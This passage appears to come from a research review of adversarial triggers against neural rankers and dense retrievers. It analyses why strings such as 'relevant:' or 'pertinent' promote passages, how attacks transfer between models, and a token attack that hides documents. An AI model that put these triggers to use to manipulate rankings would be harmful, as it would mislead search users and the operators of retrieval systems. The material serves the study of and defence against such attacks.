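Thirteen heads in the early and middle layers match query words with identical or similar words in the document. For most of these heads, the first occurrence of a query word has a large effect and later ones add little, as in BM25. Four later heads combine the matches, each for query words in a different range of rarity. The model's table of word vectors stores how rare each word is. When Lu and colleagues edited the table so that a query word counted as rarer, documents that repeated the word generally scored higher. The whole computation resembles BM25, except that words with similar meanings count as partial matches.

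Exact and similar words affect the score through the same heads, but exact matches seem to raise it far more. Documents with an added query word scored 5.1 on average, and documents with an added similar word scored −2.0. Disabling the 13 matching heads cut these averages to −4.4 and −4.6. A trigger that contains query words should therefore work on this model, on BM25 and on any ranker that has learned to match words in a similar way. A trigger made of synonyms should carry over only to neural rankers.

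To check their account, Lu and colleagues predicted the model's scores with a simple formula based on the matching and rarity signals. On 12 other datasets, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.84 with the real scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25. The formula therefore explains roughly 71% of the variation in scores (0.84 squared). Lu and colleagues also report that the formula achieves 88.4% of the cross-encoder's ranking quality, but this is weaker evidence because each query had only ten candidates and a formula with random inputs achieved 69%.

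Universal triggers are hard to explain this way, because in a pure semantic BM25, words unrelated to the query would lower a document's score. Yet *BERT Rankers are Brittle* found universal triggers that moved documents far up the rankings. Either words such as "earthquakes" partly match a surprisingly wide range of queries, or rankers also give high scores for other reasons. Lu and colleagues studied one model and did not examine its feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. Repeating their copying experiment with a universal trigger would show whether its effect passes through the 13 matching heads.

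### Words about relevance, prompt words and word pieces

Parry and colleagues suspected that a passage starting with "relevant: true" would lead monoT5 to repeat that judgement as its answer. If so, "relevant: false" should lower passages, but on the base model it raised them even more than "relevant: true" did. They cite earlier work that found neural retrievers insensitive to negation, which may be why "irrelevant" promotes passages too.

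The control string "information:" worked nearly as well as "relevant:" on the base monoT5, so the format may be the cause. A word followed by a colon at the start of a passage looks like one of the labels in monoT5's prompt. Testing "information" and "bar" with and without a colon, at the same position, would separate the effect of the word from that of the format. A stronger test would retrain monoT5 with different prompt labels. If "relevant:" then lost its effect and the new labels gained one, the prompt would be the cause.

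Parry and colleagues also suggest that longer words promote passages because they contain the token "relevant", but this can't explain all of their examples, since "relevancy" and "relevance" do not contain that string. When five copies were added to the end of passages, "relevancy" raised them by 27.6 places on ELECTRA and "relevant:" by only 6.9. A general association with relevance or importance fits these results better than a shared token does, but it does not explain why the largest monoT5 penalised all four of the longer words.

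### Shared training data and shared pretraining

The idea that attacks transfer because models learn the same patterns from data comes largely from image classification. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature f useful if it correlates with the correct label y:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ > 0

A feature that correlates with the label is non-robust if a small permitted change to the input x can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalize the use of such features. Two classifiers trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same ones, so an attack that exploits them should work on both.

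Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a trained network put them in a wrong class, then labelled them with that class. To a person, every label looked wrong. A new network trained only on these images still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The alterations therefore contained patterns that predict the classes of ordinary images. The researchers then trained five network designs on images altered using a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

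The word "nobody", which worked as a trigger on three language models, is a similar case in text. But some successful attacks do not exploit a useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who built altered images that neither transferred nor taught a new classifier anything. The disaster words that promoted documents on BERT rankers may be attacks of this kind, because they had little connection with the relevance labels. However, a trigger that looks strange may still exploit a useful pattern, since *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that brittle patterns in images are related to meaningful ones.

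Researchers could run the same experiment with rankers. They would collect irrelevant passages that triggers had promoted on the source ranker, leaving out triggers that contain query words. They would then label these passages as relevant and train a new ranker on them. If the new ranker ranked ordinary passages better than chance, the triggers would contain patterns that predict relevance. Otherwise, the triggers would probably be exploiting quirks of the source ranker.

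An imitation of MiniLM, trained on MS MARCO queries, was about as useful for attacking ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa as for attacking MiniLM. In ranking, this is the best evidence that shared training data helps triggers transfer. The evidence that shared pretraining helps is weaker. HotFlip passages barely transferred even between retrievers with the same pretraining, so shared pretraining is not enough to make them transfer, though triggers made of ordinary words might behave differently.

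To separate the two causes, a tester could train these five rankers and find triggers on the first:

| Ranker | Pretrained model | Ranking data | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | BERT | MS MARCO | Effect without transfer |
| Second copy | BERT | MS MARCO, different random start | Loss from retraining alone |
| Same pretraining | BERT | Natural Questions | Transfer through pretraining |
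| Same ranking data | ELECTRA | MS MARCO | Transfer through ranking data |
| Neither | ELECTRA | Natural Questions | Transfer through anything else |

The second copy matters most because, if triggers fail even on it, a failure on ELECTRA is not evidence that the pretrained model or the data was the cause.

### Following the source's gradient

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple estimate of how much of an attack's effect carries over. They worked with classification errors, but the same algebra applies to ranking scores. Let x be the numbers that represent a document inside a ranker, and let g_S and g_T be the gradients of the source's and target's scores at x. A small change δ raises the target's score by about

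δ · g_T

The source's own best step of length ε points along the source's gradient:

δ = ε · g_S / |g_S|

Substituting this into the first expression gives

gain on the target ≈ ε · (g_S · g_T) / |g_S| = ε · |g_T| · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The best step for the target would gain ε · |g_T|, so the transferred step achieves a fraction cos θ of what an attacker with white-box access to the target could achieve.

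Suppose the source and target gradients have lengths of 2 and 4, the cosine between them is 0.1, and the step length is 0.5. The step raises the source's score by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and the target's by 0.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.2. A step made on the target would have raised the target's score by 2.0. The transferred step therefore achieves 10% of the possible gain on the target, but that gain is 20% of the source's because the target has a steeper gradient. A transfer ratio depends on both the cosine and the gradient lengths, as well as on how many documents have scores close to the edited one.

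A cosine of 0.1 is small but well above chance. In a BERT model with 768 numbers per token, a five-token trigger has 3,840 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3,840, or 0.016. A trigger can therefore lose 90% of the possible gain when transferred between two clearly related rankers. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) attributes this kind of loss to source-specific parts of the gradient.

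Demontis and colleagues tested the estimate on six kinds of classifier that distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained sources and targets on separate images. The cosine correlated with how well transferred attacks worked compared with attacks made on the target itself. Simpler sources also tended to produce attacks that transferred better, because their errors changed less when the training images changed. This fits Wallace and colleagues' finding that searching for a trigger on two copies of one model made it weaker on the source but stronger on other models.

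Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the estimate implies that a transferred attack never beats one made on the target. But triggers made on Llama worked better on Vicuna than triggers made on Vicuna itself. Demontis and colleagues saw something similar in attacks on training data, and explain that a smoother source model can lead the search to a better solution than the target's own gradients do.

Using several source models does not fully prevent an attack from overfitting to them. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports that altered images made on four convolutional networks at once fooled those four at least 99% of the time, but fooled four transformer-based networks 32% to 68% of the time.

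### Why the estimate is rough for words

The derivation assumes a small step, but a trigger search can only replace one whole word or word piece with another. Each replacement jumps from one word vector to another, so the gradient at the first vector may poorly predict the score at the second.

Because BERT and T5 have different vocabularies, they split text into different pieces and represent the pieces with different vectors. Their gradients therefore have no common coordinates, and the cosine between them is undefined. Both models can still score the same text, so a tester can add the same few hundred words, one at a time, to the same documents and correlate the score changes on the two rankers.

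Demontis and colleagues' test on Android malware is closer to this situation. The attacker could only add features to an app, and each feature was either present or absent. When an attack may change only a few features, the best choice is those with the largest effect on the source. For a single added word, the counterpart of the cosine is then

(effect on the target of the source's best word) / (effect on the target of the target's own best word)

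The 21 strings tested on monoT5 and ELECTRA give a rough example. On the 2019 queries, monoT5's best string, "relevant:", raised passages by 6.9 places on ELECTRA. ELECTRA's own best string, "pertinent", raised them by 30.1, so the ratio is 23%. In the other direction, the ratio is negative, because "pertinent" lowered passages by 4.7 places on monoT5. Both figures are probably too favourable because tuning was done separately for each ranker.

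### Differences between vector spaces

For dense retrievers, *SentAttack* (2026) offers a proof of transfer that does not use gradients. It assumes that the source and target give every text x nearly the same vector:

|E_T(x) − E_S(x)| ≤ δ

Here E_S and E_T are the two encoders. The two models' scores for a query q and document d then differ by at most

δ · |E_T(d)| + δ · |E_S(q)|

With vectors of length 1, this is 2δ. If δ were 0.05, the scores could differ by 0.1, which may be more than the gap between the first and hundredth results.

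The algebra is correct, but the assumption is already close to the conclusion. It has to hold for adversarial texts, which are the texts on which unrelated retrievers disagree. When a HotFlip passage ranks near the top on Contriever but far from the top on ANCE, the two models are not close in this sense. The assumption is more plausible for an imitation model, and a tester could check it by comparing that model's vectors with the target's, both for passages with triggers and for ordinary ones.

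Distance between vectors is also the wrong measure for unrelated models. Applying the same rotation to all of a retriever's vectors leaves every dot product and ranking unchanged, although it may move each vector far from where it started. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proves that two models related in this way have identical best attack directions. Transfer depends on whether the models arrange features in the same pattern. In the paper's experiments, 98% of attacks transferred when correlations ran through all the features in the training data, 33% when features were correlated in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated.

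*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) finds that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal vectors transfer only if the two models' vector spaces are aligned. But HotFlip passages are input text and almost never transferred, so attacking the input does not guarantee transfer.

### Pooling, position and size

Parry and colleagues suggest that synonyms of "relevant" hardly affected ColBERT because it counts only the best match for each query token, whereas in a model that averages token vectors, every trigger token can shift the document's vector. Suppose the best matches for three query tokens have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, for a total of 2.0. Adding a trigger token whose similarities to those query tokens are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 improves only the last match, raising the total to 2.1.

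Adding vectors to a document can't lower the maximum similarities that ColBERT sums to score it, so when "information:" moved passages down ColBERT's ranking, it must have changed the vectors of the surrounding words. To separate this effect from that of the trigger's own vectors, a tester can encode the document with the trigger, remove the trigger's vectors and recompute the score. Any remaining difference from the original document's score comes from the surrounding words.

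Qian also says that ColBERTv2 resists passages made on Contriever because of its design, and that the passages have a high success rate on DPR because its architecture is similar to Contriever's. Neither explanation is secure, because the passages did even worse on Cohere's embedding model than on ColBERTv2, and HotFlip passages made on Contriever failed on DPR despite the similar architecture.

Pooling may also explain some effects of position. Some LLM-based retrievers use the last token's vector as the document's vector, which could give text at the end more influence. Cross-encoders need another explanation. In monoT5's prompt, the end of the passage comes directly before the label "Relevant:", yet monoT5 usually penalised words there. Adding neutral filler after the trigger would show whether closeness to that label matters.

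Model size has no consistent effect in the monoT5 results. The gradient estimate is a reason to check how sensitive each model is in general, because a target with steep gradients reacts strongly to almost any text. A tester can add a hundred random strings to the same documents and compare the resulting rises in rank with the trigger's. A rise of 50 places means much less if one in five random strings raises the documents as far.

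### A theorem about hidden documents

In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues offer a theorem to explain how tokens made on one LLM can hide a document from another. It rests on the idea that a good retriever gives texts on one topic similar vectors. They call a retriever f precise on a topic, with gap ε and share p, if

sim(f(Xᵢ), f(Xⱼ)) ≥ sim(f(Xₖ), f(X′)) + ε

holds for all texts Xᵢ, Xⱼ and Xₖ on the topic and for at least a share p of the texts X′ that are off topic. Even the least similar pair within the topic must then be closer than any pair made up of a text on the topic and one of those off-topic texts.

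To check this, the researchers had an LLM write ten documents on each of 24 topics. For Qwen1.5-7B, chemical engineering passed easily, with a share of 100% with no gap and 87.8% with a gap of 0.3. With no gap, American politics reached only 22.2% and Chinese politics 1.3%. One stray document can greatly lower a topic's share because the definition uses the least similar pair. Real web pages and queries would probably form looser groups than these LLM-written documents.

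If the source model scores an edited document as less similar to every text on its topic than any two of those texts are to each other, the theorem implies that the document is off topic. A precise target model gives most off-topic texts a low similarity to the query, so it will probably do the same for this document.

The inference from the source to the target does not follow, because a topic is a property of the text, and a low similarity on the source may only mean that the source is wrong about the document. One of the paper's examples is an article on ageing, about 7,000 characters long, followed by ten tokens that include "Javadoc" and "SNMP". A reader would still say that it is about ageing, so a precise target should keep it close to other texts on ageing, and the attack should fail.

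The theorem also assumes that source and target are independent, but in that case the source's mistake would not be evidence about the target. The share p describes off-topic texts in general, but an optimised document is not a random draw from them. The stated limit uses the source's similarities, while the proof uses the target's.

Li, Cao and colleagues took the documents whose similarity to the query fell or stayed level on the source model and counted how often it also fell or stayed level on the target model. This happened in 80.0% of cases in economics, 69.7% in psychology, 72.0% in biology and 58.9% in robotics. When they required a fall of at least 0.05, the shares were between 0.9% and 7.6%.

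This check replaces "off topic" with "no more similar than before", a much weaker condition. It also lacks a baseline. If 75% of all ten-token additions lowered the target's similarity, the 72% in biology would not be evidence of transfer. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) shows that random text can often succeed. Against an undefended language model, random tokens succeeded in 55% of cases on a spam-detection task, compared with 96% for optimised ones. On a password-matching task, both succeeded in 92%.

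A better test would have people judge whether each edited document is still on topic. It would then compare how often similarity drops on the target model across three groups: documents whose similarity dropped on the source model, documents whose similarity did not, and documents with random tokens.

### Results for hiding, and whether they apply to promotion

The attack had a measurable effect. Using Qwen1.5-4B, the researchers made ten tokens for each correct document and added them to it, for about 100 queries in each of four subjects. The table shows the average share of correct documents that reached the top 50.

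| Retriever | Before | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 37.5% | 15% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% | 11% |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | 6% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | 5% |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 41.9% | 39.9% | 5% |
| Granite R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | 3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% | 1% |

The loss was largest on the source's closest relative. Without a random-token control, the smaller losses may come from adding any ten unrelated tokens.

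A comparison in the paper suggests that overfitting is one cause of failure. The main version of the attack compares texts using only the source's table of word vectors, before any further processing. A version that used the source's final vectors left 43.4% of correct documents in Qwen1.5-7B's top 50, almost the same as with no attack. On EmbeddingGemma, the two versions differed little. Word vectors may transfer better because they depend less on the source's later layers, and models from the same family may also have similar word vectors.

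The theorem gives little reason to expect promotion to transfer, since many directions lead away from a topic but few lead towards a particular query. Li, Cao and colleagues say their method is unlikely to help a document that is already on topic. They also reversed the attack to promote one random document for all the economics queries, but the effect was tiny. The share of queries for which the document reached the top 50 rose from 0.23% to 0.60%. These figures are presumably averages over several runs, because one success among the 103 queries in a single run would already give 0.97%.

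A universal trigger faces a stricter limit, because one document vector must be close to many queries at once. If k query vectors are at right angles to each other, no vector can have a cosine above 1/√k with all of them. For 100 queries, that is 0.1. Real query vectors usually point in partly similar directions, which leaves more room. If every pair has a cosine of c, the limit becomes

√((1 + (k − 1) · c) / k)

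With 100 queries and c = 0.3, the limit is 0.55. An operator can therefore estimate how exposed a cosine-based retriever is to universal triggers by measuring the similarity between unrelated queries and comparing the resulting limit with the scores of ordinary relevant documents.
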